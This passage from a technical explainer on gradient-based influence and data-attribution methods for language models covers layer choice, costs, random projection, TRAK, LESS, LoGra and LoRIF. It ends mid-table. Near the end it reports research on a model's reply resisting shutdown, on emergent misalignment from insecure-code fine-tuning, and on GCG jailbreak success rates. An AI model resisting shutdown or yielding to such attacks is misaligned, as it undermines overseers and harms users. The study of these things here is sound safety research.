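The scores become 0, 1 and 2. Candidate a has a gradient only in the first layer, but giving it extra weight now also moves the second layer's parameter in the opposite direction, and the two movements cancel in the test loss. How much of a's score comes from the first layer now depends on whether the second layer can adjust. The first layer contributes 1 if the second layer stays fixed, but 1.33 if it can adjust, in which case the cross-layer term contributes −1.33.

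Most methods avoid the problem as EK-FAC does, by setting the cross-layer curvature to zero. The score is then a plain sum again, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* writes it:

$$I(z,\text{test}) \approx \sum_{l} g_{\text{test},l}^\top\,(G_l+\lambda I)^{-1} g_{z,l}$$

$G_l$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for layer $l$ alone. The approximation gives each layer a definite share of the score, and adding the stored terms for any subset of layers gives that subset's share. These shares are exact only for the approximate score.

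### The gradient of one weight matrix

The outer-product structure that EK-FAC relies on also explains what the score responds to and why some layers are cheaper than others. Take one token, and write $a$ for the vector that enters the matrix $W$ (the input activation) and $s = Wa$ for the vector that comes out. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, supplies the error signal $\delta$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output entry $s_i$, and raising the weight by a small amount raises $s_i$ by $a_j$ times that amount. By the chain rule,

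$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, a_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta a^\top$$

The dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} \delta_i a_j\, \delta'_i a'_j = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a')$$

For single tokens, then, the similarity in one weight matrix is the similarity of the error signals times the similarity of the activations.

In the output layer, both factors are easy to interpret. The activation is the final hidden state. As Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, prove for the usual language-model loss, the error signal is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct token. Consider a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The test example has hidden state (1, 0), the model predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the first token is correct, so the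 error is (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Here are two candidates:

| Candidate | Correct token | Hidden state | Error signal | Error similarity | Activation similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | first | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.368 |
| e | second | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.6, 0.2) | −0.44 | 1 | −0.44 |

Candidate e has the same hidden state as the test example, so the model predicts the same probabilities for both. A search by hidden state would rank e first, but the gradient score ranks it last because a training step on e makes the second token more likely at that hidden state, and the test example's correct token is the first.

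#### Longer texts

A text of $T$ tokens uses the same matrix at every position, so its gradient is a sum of $T$ outer products. (If the loss is an average over tokens, everything is also divided by $T$.) *Sven* (2026), a paper on an optimisation method, points out that this sum no longer factorises. The dot product of two texts compares every position in one with every position in the other:

$$\nabla_W L\cdot\nabla_W L' = \sum_{t}\sum_{u} (\delta_t\cdot\delta'_u)\,(a_t\cdot a'_u)$$

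Two texts of 512 tokens each have 262,144 such terms for each weight matrix, and only 512 of them involve the same position in both texts. Summing the errors and activations separately and then multiplying the totals would give a different number, because it would pair errors with activations from other positions.

The terms can also cancel. If d and e were two tokens of the same candidate, its score would be 0.368 − 0.44 = −0.072, which is close to zero even though each token has a sizeable effect on the test example.

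The sum can be divided by token as well as by layer, but Grosse and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the token-level contributions. If the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns from it to predict "George" after "President", the contribution appears at "President", where the model makes that prediction. A token's activation also contains information from earlier tokens, and its error signal inside the network contains information from later ones. The token with the largest contribution may therefore not be the one whose removal would change the model most.

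#### Scoring without building the gradient

The double sum needs only activations and error signals, which are already in memory during backpropagation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to score examples while the model trains. Its method, the ghost dot-product, puts the test example in the same batch as the training examples and multiplies the activations and error signals without building any per-example gradient. With GPT2-small, training and scoring together took almost the same time as training alone. Computing each example's gradient separately was more than 30 times slower.

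The technique also saves memory. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), the direct method needs memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters. For a batch of 32 and the 1.2-billion-parameter model, that would be about 150 GB. Scoring during training requires the test examples to exist before training starts, so a developer can't use it to investigate a surprising answer after release unless they have saved checkpoints.

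The ghost dot-product doesn't always use less memory or computation than building the gradient. Wang and colleagues calculate that it saves memory only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of entries in the weight matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192, it saves memory on texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) adds that the computation grows with the square of the text length and has to be repeated for every test example. With 512-token texts and the same matrix, comparing one pair takes about 5.4 billion operations. Building the candidate's gradient takes about 17 billion, but comparing it with a stored test gradient then takes only 34 million. With four or more test examples, building the gradient takes fewer operations overall.

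### How much computation each layer needs

Let $P$ be the number of parameters. In a forward pass, which runs the model on a text, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about $2P$ operations. (This leaves out the work of matching tokens inside attention, which grows with the length of the text.)

The backward pass does two calculations at every weight matrix, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. It multiplies the error signal by the transposed weights to pass it to the layer below, and it forms the outer product that gives the weight gradient. Each calculation takes about $2P$ operations per token over the whole network, so the backward pass takes about $4P$ and the full gradient, which also needs the forward pass, takes about $6P$.

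A method that needs only some of the gradients can skip part of this work. It still has to run the forward pass and carry the error signal from the top down to the lowest layer it uses, but it computes weight gradients only for the components it keeps. The table gives approximate totals per token, assuming that parameters are spread evenly over the layers.

| Gradients kept | Forward pass | Error signals | Weight gradients | Total |
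|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | $2P$ | almost none | small | $2P$ |
| All layers in the top quarter | $2P$ | $0.5P$ | $0.5P$ | $3P$ |
| One layer halfway up | $2P$ | $P$ | small | $3P$ |
| Embedding layer | $2P$ | $2P$ | small | $4P$ |
| LoRA adapters in every layer | $2P$ | $2P$ | small | $4P$ |
| Everything | $2P$ | $2P$ | $2P$ | $6P$ |

The amount of computation depends more on the depth of the lowest layer used than on the number of parameters kept. Using one layer halfway up takes about as much computation as using all the layers in the top quarter. The embedding layer is at the bottom, so the error signal has to pass through the whole network to reach it, and using its gradient alone saves only a third of the computation.

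LoRA also saves only a third of the computation, even though its adapters are small. In one setup that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the adapters had 134 million parameters in a model of 6.7 billion, or 2%. But the error signal still has to travel through the frozen weights to reach them. The output layer avoids this because its error signal comes directly from the model's predictions. For a 1.54-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues estimate that output-layer gradients take 3.11 billion operations per token, including compression, and full gradients take 9.26 billion.

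These operations are repeated for every token of every candidate. Training also takes about $6P$ operations per token, so computing full gradients for an entire pre-training corpus takes about as much compute as pre-training the model. A method like TracInCP multiplies that compute by the number of checkpoints it uses. Restricting the layers can reduce the compute for one pass through the data by a factor of three at most, so a larger reduction requires computing gradients for fewer candidates or using the same pass for many test examples.

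### How much storage each layer needs

Storage depends on how many numbers a method keeps per example and has little to do with how long they took to compute. Ran and colleagues calculate that 10,000 full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 140 terabytes at half precision (two bytes per number), whether the texts were ten tokens long or ten thousand.

An embedding gradient takes twice as much computation as an output-layer gradient but much less storage because, as *Sven* notes, it is zero except in the rows for tokens that occur in the text. With vectors of length 2,048, a text with 400 distinct tokens has at most 819,200 non-zero entries, or about 3.3 MB at four bytes each. An output-layer gradient has no rows that are exactly zero, because the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 and the same vector length,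 it takes up roughly 400 MB. In a model that uses one matrix for both layers, the gradient is the sum of the two and is no longer sparse. Zhang and colleagues treat the output layer as a separate copy and keep only its part of the gradient.

Storage comparisons often mix the effect of layer choice with the effect of compression. Zhang and colleagues list 6.2 GB per example for full gradients of the 1.54-billion-parameter model and 32.8 kB for their output-layer version. That model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a hidden state of 1,536 numbers, so an uncompressed output-layer gradient would take about 0.93 GB at four bytes per number. The choice of layer therefore reduces storage by a factor of less than 7. A random projection to 8,192 numbers reduces it by a further factor of more than 28,000, and the same projection can be applied to a full gradient.

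Full gradients may not be worth storing even with enough disk space. Grosse and colleagues found that reading them back from disk was slower than computing them again. They instead kept the test examples' gradients in memory and computed each candidate training example's gradient once, comparing it with all the test gradients before discarding it. One pass through the training data could then handle many test examples.

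The test gradients have to be stored compactly so that many fit in memory. For a text of $T$ tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of $T$ outer products, so its rank is at most $T$, which for a short text is far below the matrix's dimensions. Multiplying by the inverse curvature removes this guarantee, but Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 approximations still caused negligible error in the scores. For a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192, rank 32 means storing about 328,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which let them keep hundreds of test gradients in memory.

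### Filtering candidates before computing gradients

The other way to save computation is to use a cheap text search to choose a small set of candidates, and compute gradients only for those. The usual choices are BM25 and TF-IDF, an older family of scores that BM25 belongs to. Both give more weight to rare words. In the version that Grosse and colleagues used, a token that occurs in $n$ of the $C$ documents in a corpus has the weight

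$$\log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right)$$

and a candidate's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the test example. In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in ten of them has a weight of 11.5, and a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A shared surname therefore counts for much more than a shared "because".

Grosse and colleagues used this filter to keep the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each test example. Hinterleitner and colleagues kept only five candidates out of 988, which removed more than 99% of the gradient comparisons. They tested whether a paraphrase would retrieve its original, and they added the original to the five if BM25 had missed it. This is reasonable for comparing layers, since the candidates are the same for every layer. But their accuracy figures don't include the filter's own mistakes, and a real user couldn't add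 the missing original because they wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

A filter excludes any influential example that falls below its cut-off, however high the gradient score would have been. The examples most at risk share few words with the test example, such as a translation, a paraphrase, or a story with a similar theme. To test how far down such texts can rank, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new versions of training texts, some closer to the original than others. They then used each new version as a test example and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The table gives the average ranks.

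| Test example | Gradient scores during training (first-order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

For the heavy paraphrase, BM25 did better than either gradient method, so a filter would have done no harm. For the new text on a similar topic, a cut-off at 10,000 would have removed the original before anyone computed its gradient. In one case, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a musician and the new text was a story about a violinist who takes up jazz. Wang and colleagues take the passage's high gradient rank as evidence that it contributed to the model's ability to write such a story, but they didn't retrain the model without it. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can discard texts with high gradient scores, but not how much those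 texts contributed.

A word-based filter may lose more influential sequences when the model is larger. Grosse and colleagues looked for training sequences that influenced a reply in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of tokens with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few tokens with the reply, and the highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. A word-based filter therefore suits the smaller model much better. Some abstract matches do survive the filter, and the filtered search on the larger model still found a piece about living with chronic illness, but that search kept 10,000 candidates, far more than a cut-off of five would allow.

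Filtering also makes it harder to compare test examples. If two of them retrieve different kinds of training text, the model may have learned the two behaviours from different sources, or the filter may have supplied different candidates. Grosse and colleagues give this as a reason to search an unfiltered sample.

A filter based on the model's internal representations would let through more synonyms and paraphrases, but it could still remove influential examples on a different topic, such as the disclaimer example in *LoRIF*.

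## Keeping all layers and compressing the gradient

A method can compute the gradient for every weight matrix instead of choosing layers, then compress the result into a much shorter vector. This mainly saves storage, because each example takes up thousands or millions of numbers instead of billions. Backpropagation still has to run through the whole network. The usual compression method is random projection, which preserves dot products well, but scores that use the inverse curvature need more care.

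### What a random projection preserves

A random projection multiplies a gradient with $d$ entries by a random matrix $P$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. In a simple version, every entry of $P$ is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, chosen by a coin flip. Each of the $m$ new numbers is then a sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs, divided by $\sqrt m$.

To see why this works, take a single row, with signs $s_i$, and multiply the two projected gradients:

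$$\Big(\sum_i s_i g_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j s_j g'_j\Big) = \sum_i g_i g'_i + \sum_{i\neq j} s_i s_j\, g_i g'_j$$

The first sum on the right is the dot product, because a sign times itself is always 1. The second sum averages to zero over the random signs. In the two-parameter model, the test gradient (1, 1) and candidate a's gradient (4, 0) have a dot product of 4. The signs (+, +) give 2 × 4 = 8 and the signs (+, −) give 0 × 4 = 0, which average to 4. The estimate from one row is poor, but it improves when averaged over many rows.

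The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee. For $N$ vectors and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a number of rows on the order of $\log(N)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for every pair to satisfy, with high probability,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|g-g'\|^2 \le \|Pg-Pg'\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|g-g'\|^2$$

A similar bound holds for dot products:

$$|Pg\cdot Pg' - g\cdot g'| \le \varepsilon\,\|g\|\,\|g'\|$$

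The required number of rows doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs no more rows than a model with one million.

The error scales with the lengths of the gradients, even when their dot product is small. For two gradients that are nearly at right angles, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.011 with 8,192 rows. That hardly matters if the best candidates have cosines of 0.5. But if a million unrelated candidates have true cosines of zero, the highest estimate among them will be around 0.05, and a real contributor with a cosine of 0.03 could be hard to distinguish from them. Halving the error takes four times as many rows.

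For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a matrix with 8,192 rows would have about $10^{13}$ entries. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, points out that a dense matrix of this kind would be too large to store. Programs therefore generate the matrix piece by piece as needed, or give it a structure that takes less space.

### Why inverse curvature needs more

After projection, the influence function becomes

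$$(Pg_{\text{test}})^\top (PFP^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}(Pg_z)$$

where $F$ is the curvature matrix. Researchers have often justified this with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, argue that the lemma is about the wrong quantity. It covers distances between gradients, whereas the projection here also changes the matrix that the method inverts.

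In the two-parameter model, projecting the gradients can put the wrong candidate first. With curvatures of 4 and 1 and no damping, the candidates a, b and c score 1, 1.25 and 2, so c ranks first. Projecting onto one dimension with the signs (+, +) gives a test gradient of 2, candidate gradients of 4, 2 and 2, and a curvature of 4 + 1 = 5. The scores become 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so a ranks first. The projected curvature is a single number that divides every score, so it can't affect their order.

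Any invertible matrix with two rows gives exactly the right scores, even one that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and changes the dot products from 4, 2 and 2 to 400, 101 and 2. Preserving dot products is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preserving undamped influence scores.

Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, without damping, a projection preserves all the scores if and only if it keeps all directions of non-zero curvature distinct from one another. The projection therefore needs at least as many rows as the rank of $F$. In a model with more parameters than training examples, that rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so for a dataset of a million examples the projection would need about a million rows.

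Damping makes the requirement much weaker. What matters then is the effective dimension:

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along the $j$-th direction. A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below adds almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 directions have curvature 1, another 100,000 have curvature 0.0001, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The rank is 101,000, but the effective dimension is only about 1,009. The number of rows must be on the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, plus a smaller term for the probability of failure. Damping dominates the inverse in directions of low curvature, so errors there have little effect.

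Hu and colleagues tested this on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall once the number of rows was near the effective dimension, and 10 to 100 times that dimension was enough for good results. Strong damping makes the projected scores match the unprojected ones closely, because it makes the curvature matter less, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which checks predictions against retrained models, was usually best at an intermediate level of damping. They recommend choosing the damping first, with a large projection and a small validation set, and then finding how many rows that damping needs.

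Test examples add another source of error. If $F$ is the average outer product of the training gradients, every training gradient lies within the directions that $F$ covers, but a test gradient may point partly outside them. The outside part contributes nothing to the true score, but projection mixes the two sets of directions, so some of it leaks into the projected score. This leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, but the proof that it stays small again requires the number of rows to grow with the full rank of $F$.

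### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, made random projection a standard tool for attribution in deep networks. Their method replaces the network with a simple linear classifier whose inputs are gradients, because statisticians already knew how to estimate the effect of removing an example from such a classifier. It has five steps:

1. **Linearise the model.** TRAK describes the model's output on an example by $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It then treats $f$ as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. Since the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the result is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of $f$.
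2. **Project the gradients.** A random Gaussian matrix shortens each gradient to a vector $\phi$ of $k$ numbers, where the user chooses $k$.
3. **Compute the scores.** With the projected training gradients as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the score of candidate $i$ is
$$\phi_{\text{test}}^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$
4. **Average over several models.** Each model trains on a different random subset of the data, which smooths out differences due to the random seed.
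5. **Remove small scores.** TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction.

The factor $1-p_i$ comes from the loss. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-f})$ with respect to $f$ is $-(1-p)$, so $\phi_i(1-p_i)$ is the projected loss gradient with its sign reversed. It is close to zero for training examples the model confidently gets right. Park and colleagues note that the same formula follows from the influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix.

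The random subsets in step 4 also help when many documents state the same fact, because some subsets contain only a few of those documents, and each one then matters more.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training data, for image classifiers and for BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. TRAK's LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, which fits its scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, but TRAK needed on average over 100 times less computation. TRAK also scored much higher than influence functions and TracIn at a similar speed.

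TRAK has no damping term, so the rank requirement applies to it in full. Hu and colleagues cite its experiments as evidence that a larger projection doesn't always give better scores. TRAK's good results are compatible with the theory because LDS measures agreement with retrained models, whereas the theory is about reproducing the unprojected influence function for every possible pair of gradients. For a large language model, step 4 is the bigger obstacle, because few users can train several copies. Park and colleagues suggest using several checkpoints of one model instead.

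### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use projected gradients to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. The user supplies a few examples of the target task, and LESS searches a large pool of instructions for training examples that should lower the loss on them. It follows the TracIn approach, with no inverse curvature, so the guarantee for dot products applies directly. The procedure works like this:

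1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient for the LoRA adapters and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take.
3. Project this step to 8,192 numbers with a matrix of random signs, and store the result.
4. Compute and project the gradients of the target examples, and average them within each subtask (a benchmark's questions on law, for example).
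5. Take the cosine between candidate and subtask at each checkpoint, multiply it by the average learning rate in that epoch, and add up the results.
6. Give each candidate its best score on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

The warm-up in step 1 avoids a circular problem. A score in the style of TracIn needs checkpoints from training, but the real training run can't start until LESS has chosen the data. The Adam step also depends on running averages of earlier gradients, which the warm-up supplies. Leaving out corrections for the first few steps, the Adam step for a candidate with gradient $g$ is

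$$\Gamma = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $m$ is the running average of past gradients, $v$ is the running average of their squares, and every operation is entry by entry. The division shrinks the step for parameters whose gradients are usually large. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, nine-tenths of the weight in the numerator is on $m$. Because $m$ is the same for every candidate, the Adam steps of two candidates can be more alike than their gradients.

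LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity instead of the dot product because training examples differ in length. The loss of an example is an average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. The dot product therefore favoured short answers, and training on the examples it selected gave markedly worse results.

LoRA and the projection each make the gradient shorter. In Llama-2-7B, the adapter gradient is less than 2% of the size of the model. The adapters in the setup that Zhang and colleagues analysed have 134 million parameters, and projecting their gradient to 8,192 numbers shortens it by another factor of about 16,000. At four bytes per number, the projected gradients for 270,000 candidates at four checkpoints take up about 35 GB. The developer can reuse them for each new target task.

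Xia and colleagues report that training on the selected 5% often outperformed training on the whole pool in tests of general knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning. Examples selected with a small model also worked for larger models and other model families. These results evaluate the selected set as a whole, but LESS scores each candidate separately. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, argue that when the budget is very small, the top of the list fills up with near-duplicates. Their method adds examples one at a time, subtracting a penalty for similarity to those already chosen. With 1,350 examples, or 0.5% of a pool of the same size, it consistently outperformed LESS. It also generates some synthetic examples to fill gaps, though Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the selection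 rule.

### LoRA gradients as projections

A LoRA gradient is itself a compressed version of the full gradient, even before any random projection. With the frozen matrix $W_0$ and the adapter $BA$, the weights are

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is the $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is the $r \times n$ matrix. (Implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) Let $G$ be the gradient with respect to the full matrix $W$. A small change in the adapter changes $W$ by $dB\,A + B\,dA$, so the loss changes by

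$$\langle G,\; dB\,A + B\,dA\rangle = \langle GA^\top,\; dB\rangle + \langle B^\top G,\; dA\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The two gradients are therefore

$$\nabla_B L = GA^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top G$$

For a single token, $G$ is the outer product $\delta a^\top$ of the error signal and the activation, so the gradients for $B$ and $A$ become $\delta(Aa)^\top$ and $(B^\top\delta)a^\top$. Each gradient keeps one of these two vectors whole and reduces the other to $r$ numbers. The reduced vector is the activation in the gradient for $B$ and the error signal in the gradient for $A$.

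Developers normally start LoRA with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for $A$, $B^\top G$, is then zero for every example. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with a rank-8 adapter, this means only 16,384 of the 32,768 gradient entries carry information. These entries form the gradient for $B$, $GA^\top$, which is a random projection of $G$ because $A$ is random. If the entries of $A$ have variance $1/r$, dot products between these projections equal those between the full gradients on average.

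With a small rank, the estimate from any one matrix is noisy. At rank 8, the typical error in the similarity of two nearly perpendicular activations is about $1/\sqrt8$, or 0.35. A rank-1 adapter with $A = (0, 1)$ would turn a hidden state of (1, 0) into zero, so every candidate would score zero in that matrix. But each weight matrix has its own random $A$, so the errors partly cancel when a method sums the scores over a hundred or more matrices.

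After some training, $A$ and $B$ are no longer random, so the Johnson-Lindenstrauss guarantee no longer applies to this step. The gradient for $B$ keeps the parts of the activation that the adapter has learned to use, and the gradient for $A$ keeps the parts of the error signal that the adapter can act on. This is appropriate if the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA, because only the adapter could change. If the developer trained all the weights, adapter gradients may miss ways a candidate changed the model. Half of the adapter's gradient is zero until $B$ has changed, which suggests another reason for the warm-up in LESS. Xia and colleagues found that leaving out the warm-up gave worse selections.

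### LoGra and TrackStar

LoGra, a method by Choe, Ahn and colleagues, uses a similar structure as a deliberate projection. It can be written as an adapter with three matrices:

$$W = W_0 + P_{\text{out}}\,C\,P_{\text{in}}^\top$$

The outer matrices are random and stay fixed, and the small middle matrix $C$ is zero. By the same reasoning as for LoRA, the gradient for $C$ is $P_{\text{out}}^\top G P_{\text{in}}$. This is the full gradient compressed from both sides, and it doesn't vanish when $C$ is zero. For a text with $T$ tokens, it equals

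$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_{\text{out}}^\top\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t)^\top$$

LoGra can therefore shorten the error signals and activations before multiplying them, without building the full gradient. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, shortening both sides by a factor of 64 gives a compressed gradient of 32 by 128, or 4,096 numbers. An ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers would need a random matrix with about 69 billion entries, while LoGra's two small matrices have 1.1 million entries in total. For a text of 512 tokens, computing the compressed gradient takes about 1.1 billion operations, compared with 17 billion for the full one.

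However, the projection has to be longer to guarantee the same accuracy. Hu and colleagues show that each side has to meet the error bound separately, so the total length grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as many numbers, instead of four times as many.

LoGra then computes the damped influence function in the compressed space. It treats each weight matrix separately, as EK-FAC does, and builds the curvature matrix from the compressed training gradients. If these gradients have length $D$, the matrix has $D^2$ entries, which limits $D$ to roughly 100,000 per weight matrix in practice.

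TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues designed for tracing facts to pre-training data, uses the same two-sided projection and a related curvature estimate. It also normalises the scores. As *Under the Influence* explains, the influence function is the dot product of two "whitened" gradients, $\tilde g = H^{-1/2}g$, and TrackStar divides each of them by its length. The score is then

$$\cos(\tilde g_{\text{test}}, \tilde g_z)$$

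so gradient length has no effect on it, as with the plain cosine. Whitening might also seem to solve the problem with projections, because the lemma does cover dot products of whitened gradients. But that would require whitening before projecting, and computing $H^{-1/2}$ for all the parameters is infeasible.

### LoRIF

LoGra and TrackStar produce more accurate scores when they keep more numbers, but storage and the curvature matrix limit how many they can keep. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues raise this limit with two further approximations.

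The first compresses each candidate's gradient again. The two-sided projection reduces a weight matrix's gradient to a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix. LoRIF approximates this smaller matrix by an outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, or by a sum of $c$ such products, and stores only the vectors, which takes $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$. The largest weight matrix in Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, has about 350 million entries. In one comparison, LoGra shortened each side of its gradient by a factor of 512 and stored 84 × 16 = 1,344 numbers. LoRIF shortened each side by a factor of only 64, which left 672 × 128 = 86,016 numbers, but it stored only 672 + 128 = 800.

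The second approximation replaces the large curvature matrix with its $r$ strongest directions. If these directions are the columns of $V$, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the curvature along the $j$-th one, the inverse becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - V\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\Big)V^\top\Big)$$

LoRIF therefore starts with a plain dot product and subtracts most of the similarity along the directions of highest curvature. The fractions it subtracts have the same form as the terms that add up to the effective dimension, so the number of directions worth keeping also depends on the damping.

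Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT2-small, with about 233,000 training sequences and 487 test examples, and ran the competing methods themselves.

| Method | LDS | Storage for training gradients | Time to score all test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, no projection | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, largest | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
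| TrackStar, largest | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| Projected dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |

The projected dot product and the largest LoGra setting keep the same number of values per example, so most of the difference between 0.058 and 0.312 comes from the curvature correction. On this measure, the correction matters far more than the choice of projection method. EK-FAC had the highest LDS, but it recomputes the training gradients for every new batch of test examples.

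The extra compression loses information. In GPT2-small, a single outer product captures only 30% to 38% of a projected gradient's squared length. With the same projection and curvature directions, storing the projected gradients in full gave an LDS of 0.353, while storing one outer product gave 0.207. But full storage took 2,298 GiB, compared with 17 GiB for the compressed version. For the same storage, a larger projection with cruder factors was better than a smaller projection with more accurate ones.

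Retraining on random subsets is impractical for larger models, so Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead. They trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked training examples and measured how much the probability of the test output rose. For OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra scored 0.546% with 1,639 GiB of storage, while LoRIF scored 0.495% with 81 GiB and 0.986% with 647 GiB. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, LoGra scored 0.177% with 1,815 GiB, and LoRIF scored 0.391% with 1,335 GiB.

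These large-scale results are weaker evidence about what caused a prediction, because the tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step, not of removing an example. The score correlated closely with LDS across the gradient methods on GPT2-small, which gives some reason to trust it. In the leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small, LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects and LoGra's had 0.365, both much too low to rank individual examples reliably.

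The first pass through the data is still slow. For Apertus-70B, computing and storing the index took about 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, after which scoring 1,000 test examples took 14 minutes. Building the index makes sense for someone who expects to investigate the same model many times.

### Tracing a loss of safety to training data

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) uses SimpleLoRIF, a simplified version of LoRIF, to filter a large fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make it easier to get harmful answers from a model, even when none of the training examples looks harmful. SimpleLoRIF searches for training examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers.

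SimpleLoRIF drops the curvature correction. It also uses only the last four layers, so the backward pass can stop early. For each weight matrix in those layers, it projects the gradient to 32 by 32 and stores one outer product, which takes 64 numbers. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, computing the gradients to score all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

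Reddy and colleagues chose these settings with a separate test on mathematics problems, which measured how well gradient similarity predicted which test problems a model would newly solve after training. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved problem scores higher than a randomly chosen problem from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. AUC was 0.65 with two layers and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight gave little further improvement. Projection size had little effect, unlike in the experiments with LoRIF, but the tasks are quite different and SimpleLoRIF has no curvature matrix to preserve.

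They first applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the model's harmful answers. The insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

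For the main experiment, they removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned several models on the remaining data and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
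|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
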